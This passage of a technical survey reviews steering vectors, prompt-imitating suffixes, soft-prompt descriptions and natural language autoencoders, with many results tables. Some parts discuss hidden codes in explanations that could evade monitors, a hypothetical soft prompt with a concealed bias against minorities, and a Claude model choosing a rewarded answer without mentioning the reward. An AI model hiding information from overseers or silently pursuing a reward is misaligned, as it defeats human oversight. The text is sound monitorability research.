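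Their main experiment added random directions at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting texts. The average Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B, and values below 0.2 are by convention negligible. Some other tests gave larger values, up to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. Small values are hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the original vector affected the text, because two vectors with no effect would also get a $d$ near zero.

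However, adding a perpendicular direction of the same length as the steering vector shifted the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Some of this shift may be harmless, since raising every score equally changes no probability, but these directions clearly do not satisfy $Jv_0 = 0$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath see support in a comparison between adding a perpendicular vector and replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. In Qwen, the addition shifted the scores only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as the replacement did. A model that responded equally to every direction would give almost the same ratio. Adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by one length, while swapping one vector for another at right angles moves it by $\sqrt 2$ lengths, so the predicted ratio is $1/\sqrt 2$, or about 0.71.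 Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so it may be less sensitive to some of the added directions.

The experiments therefore show that a politeness classifier fails to detect many changes to a politeness vector. They don't show that the model's output stays the same, which would be a stronger result. But someone who judges a vector only by such a classifier faces a similar practical problem to the one they would face if the output didn't change.

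Work on out-of-context reasoning provides better evidence for the general idea. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function from different random starting values, the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename, even though that vector also worked well in early layers. Non-identifiability would explain this. Training puts no pressure on a vector to change in directions that don't affect the output, so the random starting values would remain there as noise.

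If so, one solution is to remove the noise. Under the linear approximation, only one of the vectors with a given effect has no ineffective part. It is the shortest of them, and everyone could agree to read that one. Another solution is to read the effect instead of the vector, as Hiramatsu and colleagues do when they describe steered responses. Two vectors that make the model write the same texts will then get the same description. A single reading taken from the vector's position needs a separate test of whether it predicts what the model does.

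### Suffixes that imitate a steering vector

Another way to turn a steering vector into text is to search for a prompt that has the same effect. Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt reproduces a steered model's activations exactly, but a prompt might still come close enough. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested this with vectors that make small models answer English questions in German.

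Chat models receive a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the start of the response. Akar added the steering vector to the activations at these positions in four layers and recorded the results as targets $t_{\ell,p}$ for layer $\ell$ and position $p$. A token-swapping search then looked for a 20-token suffix $s$ that, placed after the question $x$, produces similar activations $a_{\ell,p}$ without any steering:

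$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2$$

On 30 questions, Gemma 2 2B answered in German 90.0% of the time with the vector added at those positions and 86.7% of the time with suffixes, a difference of one question. Searching for a suffix that makes the model begin with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:") worked only 36.7% of the time. The activations evidently guided the search better than a fixed opening sentence did.

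Akar also searched for one suffix to use with every question, with 20 questions for the search and 30 new ones for testing. In some runs, a language model rewrote the suffix as fluent text, either halfway through the search or at the end. The table shows how often the models answered in German, with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter.

| Model | Separate suffix for each question | One suffix, new questions | Rewritten halfway, new questions | Rewritten at the end |
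|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7% | 73.3% | 96.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96.7% | 80.0% | – | – |

Rewriting the suffix halfway through the search gave the best results and helped the suffix work on other models. Without rewriting, the suffix from Gemma 2 2B worked on the 9B version only 5% of the time (measured on the search questions), compared with 100% with rewriting. But the search kept swapping tokens for another 125 steps after the rewrite, so the final suffixes were probably not fluent. Starting a search from "Please answer in German" gave about the same success rates as starting from a row of x's, and Akar concluded that the search does not preserve coherence.

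Only a suffix rewritten at the end is sure to be readable, and its success depended heavily on the rewriter. The success rate for Gemma fell from 70% to zero when Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting instead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have detected a link to German in the garbled suffix and written a request for German. The rewrite would then be a useful guess about the suffix, but not a translation of it. Akar describes the unrewritten suffixes as mostly uninterpretable and didn't measure the readability of any of them.

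Soft suffixes, made of free vectors, matched the targets more closely than token suffixes could. With the steering vector at half the usual strength, soft suffixes made Gemma answer in German 96.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for token suffixes. Replacing each soft vector with its nearest token reduced the rate to zero.

Akar then did the reverse, recovering steering vectors from the suffixes by subtracting the activations without a suffix from those with one. The average of these vectors over all 30 questions, added at double strength, produced German answers 80.0% of the time. Vectors recovered from each question's own suffix did so 63.3% of the time, so averaging apparently removes effects specific to one suffix.

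Text and vector can therefore replace each other fairly well for this behaviour, but German is an easy case because three words describe the vector and an instruct model has learned to obey them. On a second behaviour, refusing requests less often, the suffixes imitated the vector less well and transferred poorly to other models. How closely the activations match also doesn't fully determine the behaviour, since rewriting halfway through improved the German rate without noticeably reducing the final loss.

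### Written instructions as the rival

People who know what they want a model to do can write it down as an instruction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares such instructions with steering. The model being tested has to respond to an ordinary request while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, a language model turns a description of the concept into an instruction to include it. A language model then scores each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every kind of steering they tried.

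Better training has since narrowed the gap. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained each vector's strength together with its direction, and added the vector to only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. Their comparison includes some scores from earlier work:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
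| Learned vector, added at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Learned vector, added at a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | – | 0.546 | – |

The best vectors now beat the written instruction on two of the three models, but they impair the model more. Gemma 2 9B solved 93.0% of a set of school mathematics problems without an instruction to include some concept, and 88.6% with one. It solved about 67% with a vector at a few prompt tokens and less than 10% with a vector at every token. However, vectors are harder to override than an instruction when the user's text tells the model to avoid the concept.

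*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that ordinary steering falls short because a steering vector usually has the same strength at every token, while an instruction changes activations by different amounts at different tokens. A method that estimates a separate strength for each token from the activations compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. It still did worse than prompting on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions, because one direction can't represent everything such an instruction requires.

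AxBench favours written instructions in one respect, because every concept in it comes with a description. A vector trained to improve a score may have an effect that nobody has described, so there would be no written instruction to compare it with.

### What readable features cost

In the last row of the table, steering can use only directions that already have names. On Gemma 2 9B, a sparse autoencoder feature scored 0.546, about 60% of the best learned vector's score and half of the written instruction's. It scored higher than the difference between average activations, so a named feature isn't always the weaker choice.

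Bad names account for some of the loss. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They named a feature after a tag if the feature was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches on each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA fine-tuning, though still below written instructions. They closed most of the gap with instructions in getting the model to include the concept.

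This task was easier than the original benchmark because Jørgensen and Hansen started with features and kept those for which they had found a good name, whereas Wu and colleagues started with a concept and needed a direction for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that a well-chosen name can accurately describe what a feature does, even though they chose most of the names by looking only at when the feature was active. It doesn't show that every concept someone might want has a feature. For a concept without one, the user must choose between a learned vector without a name and a written instruction.

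## Describing a soft prompt in words after training

A hard prompt has to control the model and make sense to a reader, and it often does only one. Another approach is to leave the soft prompt unrestricted during training and have a language model describe it afterwards. The soft prompt keeps all its power because the description doesn't replace it. The description only has to be accurate, but readers can easily mistake a fluent description for an accurate one.

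### Asking the model directly

The simplest method is to put the learned vectors in the model's input and ask the model what they mean. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) does this with neologisms, new words whose embeddings are trained on examples of some behaviour. The model answers questions about the new word, such as what its synonyms are. The paper warns that the answers may be unrelated to the word or made up. It therefore proposes plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word with the model's description and measures how well the description produces the same behaviour.

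Direct questions work less well for ordinary soft prompts. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tried them on the "Be concise." vectors for Gemma 3 4B. One answer mentioned summarising an instruction "in a concise way", but another was just "Rewrite." For vectors that made the model respond in Spanish, every description came out in Spanish. The soft prompt was still changing the model's output when the model was asked to describe it. A reader could work out what these vectors do from the descriptions, but could have done so equally well from the model's answers to any other question.

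After the vectors had been trained inside sentences such as "Be ___.", the model output "Be concise." and "Please respond in Spanish." This restriction did not weaken the conciseness vectors, which removed 99% of the KL divergence from the instructed model, slightly more than the ordinary ones did.

Vectors trained inside sentences did worse than ordinary ones when the target was a steering vector that turns a chatbot's answers into moody literary prose. They removed 66% of the divergence, compared with 76% for ordinary ones. The descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and an instruction to become a conduit for the voice of "Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't exist. There was no original instruction to check these against, and the post doesn't report whether asking for Ballard's style produces similar prose.

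### Copying activations into a second prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, avoid asking about the vectors at the input. Their method, InSPEcT, copies the activations that the model computes from them into a different prompt:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activation $p_i^{\ell}$ at each of its $n$ positions, at some layer $\ell$.
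2. Write a second prompt that lists a few other tasks with their labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with $n$ placeholders, each an "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt. At some layer $\ell^*$, replace the activation of each placeholder with the recorded one: $x_i^{\ell^*} \leftarrow p_i^{\ell}$.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it treats the copied activations as one more task in the list, it should write out that task and its labels.

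Unlike nearest-token projection, this method interprets all the vectors together, and the description can be longer or shorter than the soft prompt. It also lets the model process the vectors through some of its layers. That could matter because, in the image model that drew a sombrero from a vector near "strawberry", the early layers still processed the vector much like its nearest word.

Ramati and colleagues used three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion weights, and the five tasks from the waywardness experiments. They trained 12 soft prompts per task, with 7 to 56 vectors each, and saved versions during training. They left TREC out of the results because its prompts had low accuracy and poor descriptions.

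Each description received two scores: the share of the task's labels it contained, and ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with a correct description. The best descriptions named every label and had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9. One of these, for SST-2, was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally improved as a soft prompt became more accurate, and longer soft prompts had better descriptions.

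Word overlap tends to overstate a description's accuracy, though. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1. Of the 36 descriptions that scored above 0.8 on ROUGE-1, half got a 2 and only four got a 4.

Choosing which layers to use is also difficult. Kongsomjit and colleagues, who later used InSPEcT for comparison, counted 1,024 possible pairs of layers for an 8-billion-weight Llama and found no recommendation for which pair to use. They chose the pair that gave the best descriptions of tasks they already knew. An inspector could also choose a pair by testing it on known tasks, but not by testing it on the prompt under inspection, because that prompt's true content is unknown.

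### Label words without a description

The list of example tasks might give the model too much help, so Ramati and colleagues also tried an empty second prompt and one containing only the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". With the empty prompt, a soft prompt for news topics made the model write "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports! Politics!" and continue through health, fashion and gaming. This output includes all four correct topics, which can't have come from the examples.

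But this output may not be a description. Training had made the model more likely to write those label words after a news item, and the copied activations may have had the same effect in a new place, just as the Spanish vectors made the model write Spanish. This would also help explain why descriptions improved with accuracy, because a soft prompt can't classify news correctly until it gets the model to write the right labels.

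The words still give an inspector some accurate information, but the inspector could also find the labels by running the soft prompt on a few news items and reading the output. A useful baseline would have another language model guess the task from those inputs and outputs, much as the work on evil twins used GPT-4 to guess prompts from their responses. InSPEcT would have to beat this baseline to show that reading the activations is worthwhile.

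Ramati and colleagues didn't intend the descriptions to replace soft prompts, but they tried a few as prompts anyway:

| Task | Description used as a prompt | Accuracy, soft prompt | Accuracy, description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment" | 95% | 8.4% |
| SST-2 | "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral" | 90% | 75% |
| Subj | A sentence explaining what "subjective" means | 96% | 62% |

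The model scored 8.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four news topics, so it was probably not answering with a topic. This description would fail plug-in evaluation, although it names all four topics and adds only one wrong one. The SST-2 description kept about 63% of the gain over guessing, even though it wrongly includes "neutral".

### Finding shortcuts

Researchers can also use InSPEcT to study how a soft prompt does its task. Ramati and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Certain words in SNLI occur unusually often with one label, so a model can score well by relying on those words rather than on the logical relation between the sentences.

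Researchers trained ten soft prompts, each made of 14 vectors, and copied their activations into the prompt "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task". Early in training, words from a published list of SNLI's shortcuts appeared in the answers more often than before training. Other common words and randomly chosen words became slightly less frequent.

Ramati and colleagues then checked the answers against the model's behaviour. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" truly belong to a label and the model gives that label to 70% of them, its bias towards that label is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the answers contained shortcut words and centred on zero when they didn't, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹).

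This is better evidence of faithfulness than a list of labels because the answers predict mistakes, but it is still only a correlation. The comparison pools versions from different stages of training, so shortcut words and bias might both increase with training even if the words don't reflect the bias. Ramati and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which is to edit a description, turn it back into a soft prompt and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. They also knew which words to look for, whereas someone inspecting a prompt for a new task would not.

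Incomplete descriptions can also mislead. Soft prompts for SST-5 were only 50% to 60% accurate, and their descriptions often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral" out of the five grades. Ramati and colleagues suggest that these soft prompts may not recognise the full range. With these prompts, the model did confuse neighbouring grades, but it still labelled 43.1% of terrible reviews "terrible". The descriptions omit that word, so a reader who took them literally would have expected the model never to use it.

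### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model specifically to describe soft prompts. They collected tasks that came with written instructions and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each one. This gave them pairs of a soft prompt $P$ and a description $t$, with 539 tasks for training and 96 held out for testing. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same model the soft prompts were made for, to maximise

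$$\sum_{(P,t)} \log \Pr(t \mid P).$$

The translator receives the vectors in place of token embeddings and writes the description one token at a time. Because 539 descriptions are few for this purpose, ten paraphrases of each were added. With the paraphrases, the translator's descriptions scored 0.18 on average when used as prompts, up from 0.12 without them.

Some translations of held-out prompts were very good. For a task that involved filling a blank in a question from two options and answering "A" or "B", the translator wrote an instruction to identify the correct option and return "A" or "B". InSPEcT produced a repetitive instruction to "use the same words to create a new answer".

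Other translations gave the right labels but described the wrong task. One task was to judge whether one sentence could be the result of another. The translator correctly gave the labels as "plausible" and "not plausible", but it described the task as judging whether an explanation for a "plot hole or inconsistency" was plausible, and the task did not involve a plot hole. The translation of a soft prompt for SST-5 was worse, describing the task as sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". That description is as fluent as the correct ones, so a reader could not tell from the text that it is wrong.

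Kongsomjit and colleagues used a separate translator and found that an inaccurate soft prompt can still have a good description. They generated small datasets in which every sentence belonged to one of five related words. A soft prompt for "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow" classified only 41% of sentences correctly, yet the translator's output included all five words. For another soft prompt with 93% accuracy, the output had "model", "google" and "echolocation" instead of "gps", "lidar" and "radar".

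They suggest that a soft prompt can encode the right instructions even when an 8-billion-weight model fails to follow them. A simpler explanation is that the words are near-synonyms, so training can teach the model which five words to use without teaching it how to choose between them. The translator then recovers those words.

### What the 32% measures

Kongsomjit and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them as prompts on the held-out tasks. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the right answer and takes word order into account. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the translator's descriptions 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%.

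These percentages are plain ratios. For retained gain, the natural baseline is their generic prompt, "You will be given some input. Provide your best prediction of the output." It appears to have scored slightly below InSPEcT's descriptions, which averaged about 0.09. If its score was 0.09, the translator's retained gain is

$$\frac{0.22 - 0.09}{0.70 - 0.09} \approx 21\%,$$

and if it was 0, the retained gain is 31%. The true figure should lie between these. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the generic prompt, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's.

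The translator isn't the main reason the figure is low, because the original written instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. Even a perfect translation would probably keep about a third of the soft prompts' score. A quarter of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the original instruction. Further training that rewarded the best-scoring descriptions raised the average score only to 0.23.

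Much of the soft prompts' advantage may come from the format of the answers. If the right answer is "B" and the model writes a ten-word sentence containing "B", precision is 1/10 and recall is 1, so the F1 version of the score is 0.18. Training a soft prompt on hundreds of examples gets the model to write "B" and stop. An instruction can specify this format, but an 8-billion-weight model may not follow it. Consistent with this, the translator's descriptions and the original instructions both scored higher on GPT-4o mini, while InSPEcT's descriptions fell behind the generic prompt there.

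Some of the 0.22 also came from information outside the soft prompt. For each task, Kongsomjit and colleagues sampled ten descriptions and kept the one that scored best on the task's training examples, which an inspector who has only the vectors couldn't do. Without this selection, the average was 0.18, or 26% of the soft prompts' score.

### The same procedure without the soft prompt

A description can also do well because the procedure that produced it was helpful, whatever the vectors contained. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests for this in its experiments on finding objects in specialised images. When asked directly about its learned vectors, the model usually described the space character from which they had started. The paper therefore uses a less direct method, called SOFT2HARD:

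1. Give the model each training image together with the soft prompt, and ask it to describe the objects it has to find.
2. Have the model condense these descriptions into one instruction.
3. Remove the soft prompt and test the model with the instruction alone.

The control uses the same steps without the soft prompt from the beginning. The scores below measure how accurately the model finds and outlines the objects, averaged over 20 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100.

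| Given to the frozen model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Instruction found by GEPA | 11.6 |
| Instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt (SOFT2HARD) | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

The SOFT2HARD instruction gained 1.7 points over using the names alone, but only 0.3 of those points can be credited to the soft prompt. The 1.7 points equal 44% of the soft prompt's own gain, and the instruction beat GEPA. However, the instruction written without the soft prompt achieved 36% of that same gain, so the 44% figure makes the translation look more successful than it was.

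Even those 0.3 points are uncertain. Using the soft prompt in the first step raised scores on ten datasets by an average of 1.9 points and lowered them on the other ten by an average of 1.4. Scores varied by 20% to 28% between repeated training runs. The largest improvement, 4.1 points on aerial images, comes from only two datasets. The paper describes the benefit as real but limited to certain datasets, but more runs would be needed to distinguish such a benefit from noise.

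The instructions also transferred poorly to a newer Qwen model, although text is supposed to have the advantage of working across models. The original vectors, which happened to fit the new model, scored 11.6 to the instructions' 9.3 and did better on 18 of the 20 datasets. The new model scored 9.9 without either, so the instructions may have made it slightly worse.

The control matters most for SOFT2HARD because the model is given the training images while it writes. Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator receives only the vectors, so when it names the unusual labels of a held-out task, that information must come from the soft prompt. But their selection step does use examples, so a matching control would be to take ten descriptions written for other tasks, keep the one that does best on the same examples, and compare its score with 0.22.

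### What the translator has no reason to mention

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns what a task is but not how the soft prompt solves it, because the descriptions it learned from never say how. Suppose one soft prompt classifies film reviews by their overall tone and another goes by the last sentence. If the training data describes both as "Classify each review as positive or negative", training rewards the translator for giving both that description and penalises it for mentioning the difference.

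The same would happen with the careful seller's soft prompt, which ranks job applications fairly except those from members of a minority. The translator has learned only from soft prompts trained to match their descriptions, so its most probable description would be an ordinary instruction to rank applications, with no mention of the minority.

Kongsomjit and colleagues propose teaching the translator about methods by building tasks from known parts, such as counting how often a negative word appears. The descriptions would list these parts. But a soft prompt trained on such a task may rely on a shortcut instead of counting, and the translator would then learn to report a method that the soft prompt doesn't use. Before training the translator, someone would have to test what each soft prompt in the training data makes the model do, for example on inputs where counting and the shortcut give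 different answers.

InSPEcT doesn't learn from task descriptions, so nothing rewards it for hiding such differences, and its answers on SNLI did mention shortcuts. But it depends on the inspector asking a suitable question and the model answering correctly. Neither method penalises a description for what it omits. Training descriptions so that another model can rebuild the original vector from them is one way to penalise omissions.

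## Passing activations through written descriptions

In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes a vector in words and another rebuilds the vector from those words alone. Training scores both models on the reconstruction error, which penalises descriptions that omit information about the vector.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method to study Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Anthropic presented it to the public as a way to understand what Claude thinks but doesn't say. The training uses activations from ordinary text, but other researchers have since applied the method to steering vectors, both to name existing ones and to build new ones from edited text.

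### From an activation to text and back

The method uses two altered copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and writes an explanation $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and outputs a vector, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Both learn to reduce the average squared error

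$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$ is the verbaliser's distribution over explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. A gradient can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that led to good copies more likely.

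The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the copies have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so converting activations to text and back lost between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. The score also counts errors in every direction equally. An error in a direction that hardly affects the output, like those in the argument about non-identifiability, lowers the score as much as an equally large error in a direction that controls behaviour. A small component behind a rare but dangerous behaviour might contribute almost nothing to the score.

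### Where the readability comes from

The training error depends only on how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from the explanation, so the explanation doesn't have to be true or even in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the text readable with two additions.

One is a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote short lists of what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next word. The verbaliser then learned to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. The fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 before any reinforcement learning, so guesses by a model that had never seen the activations were enough to reach about half of the final score.

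The other addition is a penalty for drifting from the style of those lists. With $r$ as the reward for a good copy, the verbaliser maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(h,z)\,]-\beta\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\mathrm{AV}_0(\cdot\mid h)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{AV}_0$ is the verbaliser as it was after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It works like a fluency penalty, except that it rewards closeness to one particular style instead of to language in general.

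Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't directly measure how much is lost by adding this penalty, which would require runs with and without it, but they report some indirect evidence. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went up, so searching for good copies does not by itself produce readable text. Even with both additions, the writing got steadily worse during training. Some of this decline was avoidable. The reward used the logarithm of the error, and in informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was much better at the same fraction of variance explained, although training was slower.

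Text can also look readable while carrying its information in a private code, for example in the choice between two synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered text were only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same for a publicly released autoencoder for a Qwen model. Having another model reword an explanation did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with one from a different conversation.

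In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did find private codes in a much simpler setting, where small models described invented stories and market scenes. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser learned false wordings that the reconstructor trained with it relied on. A reconstructor trained separately mostly ignored them. The two models can therefore develop a code, but in the large models the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

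### Steering with an edited explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, it can also turn a change of text into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends "had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference to the original activation:

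$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

At a sufficient strength $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Subtracting one copy from the other probably helps because it removes errors that both share. Replacing the activation outright with the edited copy didn't change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. It did work on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had found rhyme planning.

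The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did. But small changes to the prompt affected this behaviour, and it apparently didn't occur at all through the model's public interface.

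Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used edited explanations for a longer task, making a small reasoning model check its work less often. Qwen3-1.7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and many paragraphs begin with "Wait" or "But". Vitenko trained an autoencoder for this model and then

1. recorded the activations at 35 paragraph breaks in one solved competition problem, each just before a paragraph that began with such a word;
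2. had the verbaliser explain each activation, which it did in several paragraphs, the last of them a prediction of the text to come;
3. replaced that last paragraph with a fixed one, which predicts that the derivation simply continues;
4. rebuilt an activation from each version, took the differences and averaged them into a single direction, $N$.

Vitenko first tested whether single edits did what their wording suggests by adding the difference from one edit at one paragraph break, at low strength. At breaks just before a "Wait", the next paragraph expressed doubt 96.5% of the time without steering, 94.1% with a random vector and 74.2% with the edit. At ordinary breaks, a different edit, which predicted doubt, raised the share of paragraphs expressing doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%.

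Vitenko then added the averaged direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. The main alternative was a difference-of-means direction, $D$, which involves no text. Vitenko computed $D$ from 297 correct solutions by subtracting the average activation before "Wait" paragraphs from the average before ordinary ones. A third method was a written instruction to solve the problem concisely.

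| Method | Tokens saved, 997 easy GSM8K questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited explanations ($N$) | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Difference of means ($D$) | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Instruction to be concise | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random directions | −18.9% to 0% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0 to +0.35 |

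$N$ shortened the reasoning most but also lost the most accuracy, so the table alone doesn't show that it is the better direction. The two directions also had different strengths. Vitenko chose each strength on separate questions, aiming for the largest saving that kept the loss within two points, and $N$'s ended up twice as high as $D$'s. At half strength, on 400 other questions from the same source as MATH-500, $N$ saved 29.8% and lost 1.62 points. That is about one and a half times $D$'s saving for a similar loss, which suggests that the readable route did not reduce power here. The instruction is still a strong alternative, since it raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the 322 GSM8K questions that the model hadn't reliably solved, while $N$ made no clear difference on them.

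The edited sentence only partly describes what $N$ does. In a small test at equal strength, $N$ and $D$ each removed about 90% of the doubting paragraphs, but $N$ shortened the median length of the reasoning by 55% and $D$ by only 27%. On hard competition problems, $N$ made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, which a reader would not predict from a sentence about continuing a derivation. Subtracting $N$ added doubting paragraphs, but a direction averaged from the edits that predict doubt did not.

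It's also unclear how much the explanations contributed. Vitenko didn't try rebuilding activations from two hand-written texts, one predicting doubt and the other a continuation. If the difference between those activations worked as well as $N$, the effect would be due to the reconstructor alone, whether or not the verbaliser had described anything correctly. This is a real possibility, because the fraction of variance explained was only 0.304 on activations from reasoning, and one explanation quoted a sentence that wasn't in the solution.

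### Can it read a difference?

Steering vectors are usually differences between activations, but the verbaliser learns only from whole activations. Sparse autoencoders failed on steering vectors because of the same mismatch, since subtraction cancels what all activations have in common.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested released autoencoders for four models on word arithmetic. For example, subtracting the activation for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" should produce an activation whose explanation mentions "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, 80% to 87% of explanations contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. In cases where explanations of the added word's activation alone never contained the expected word, explanations of the combination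 still did 77% to 82% of the time.

This is an easier test than a steering vector, because adding two activations and subtracting one leaves the common part in place. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested true differences, using versions of the models trained to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's at the same token. The explanations revealed the word for most of the altered models, and further training on differences improved the results for words left out of that training. So the verbaliser works better on differences than a sparse autoencoder's encoder does, at least when the difference amounts to one word.

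### Naming steering vectors whose purpose is known

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, compared autoencoders with a different way of putting a vector into words. Their model writes an example instead of a description. For a direction $v$, it learns to write a text $x$ that maximises

$$s(v,x)=\max_t\,\cos\big(v,h_t(x)\big),$$

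where $h_t(x)$ is the activation of the original, frozen model at token $t$. Given a vector for war, it should write a passage that makes the model's activations point in that direction.

The next test was whether GPT-5.6 Sol could use both kinds of text to identify steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. The test used 334 vectors for concepts from AxBench and 119 trained vectors for behaviours. Each concept vector was the difference between the average activations for 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol read eight texts per vector and picked the matching concept from ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

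| Texts shown to the judge | 334 concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Explanations from the autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
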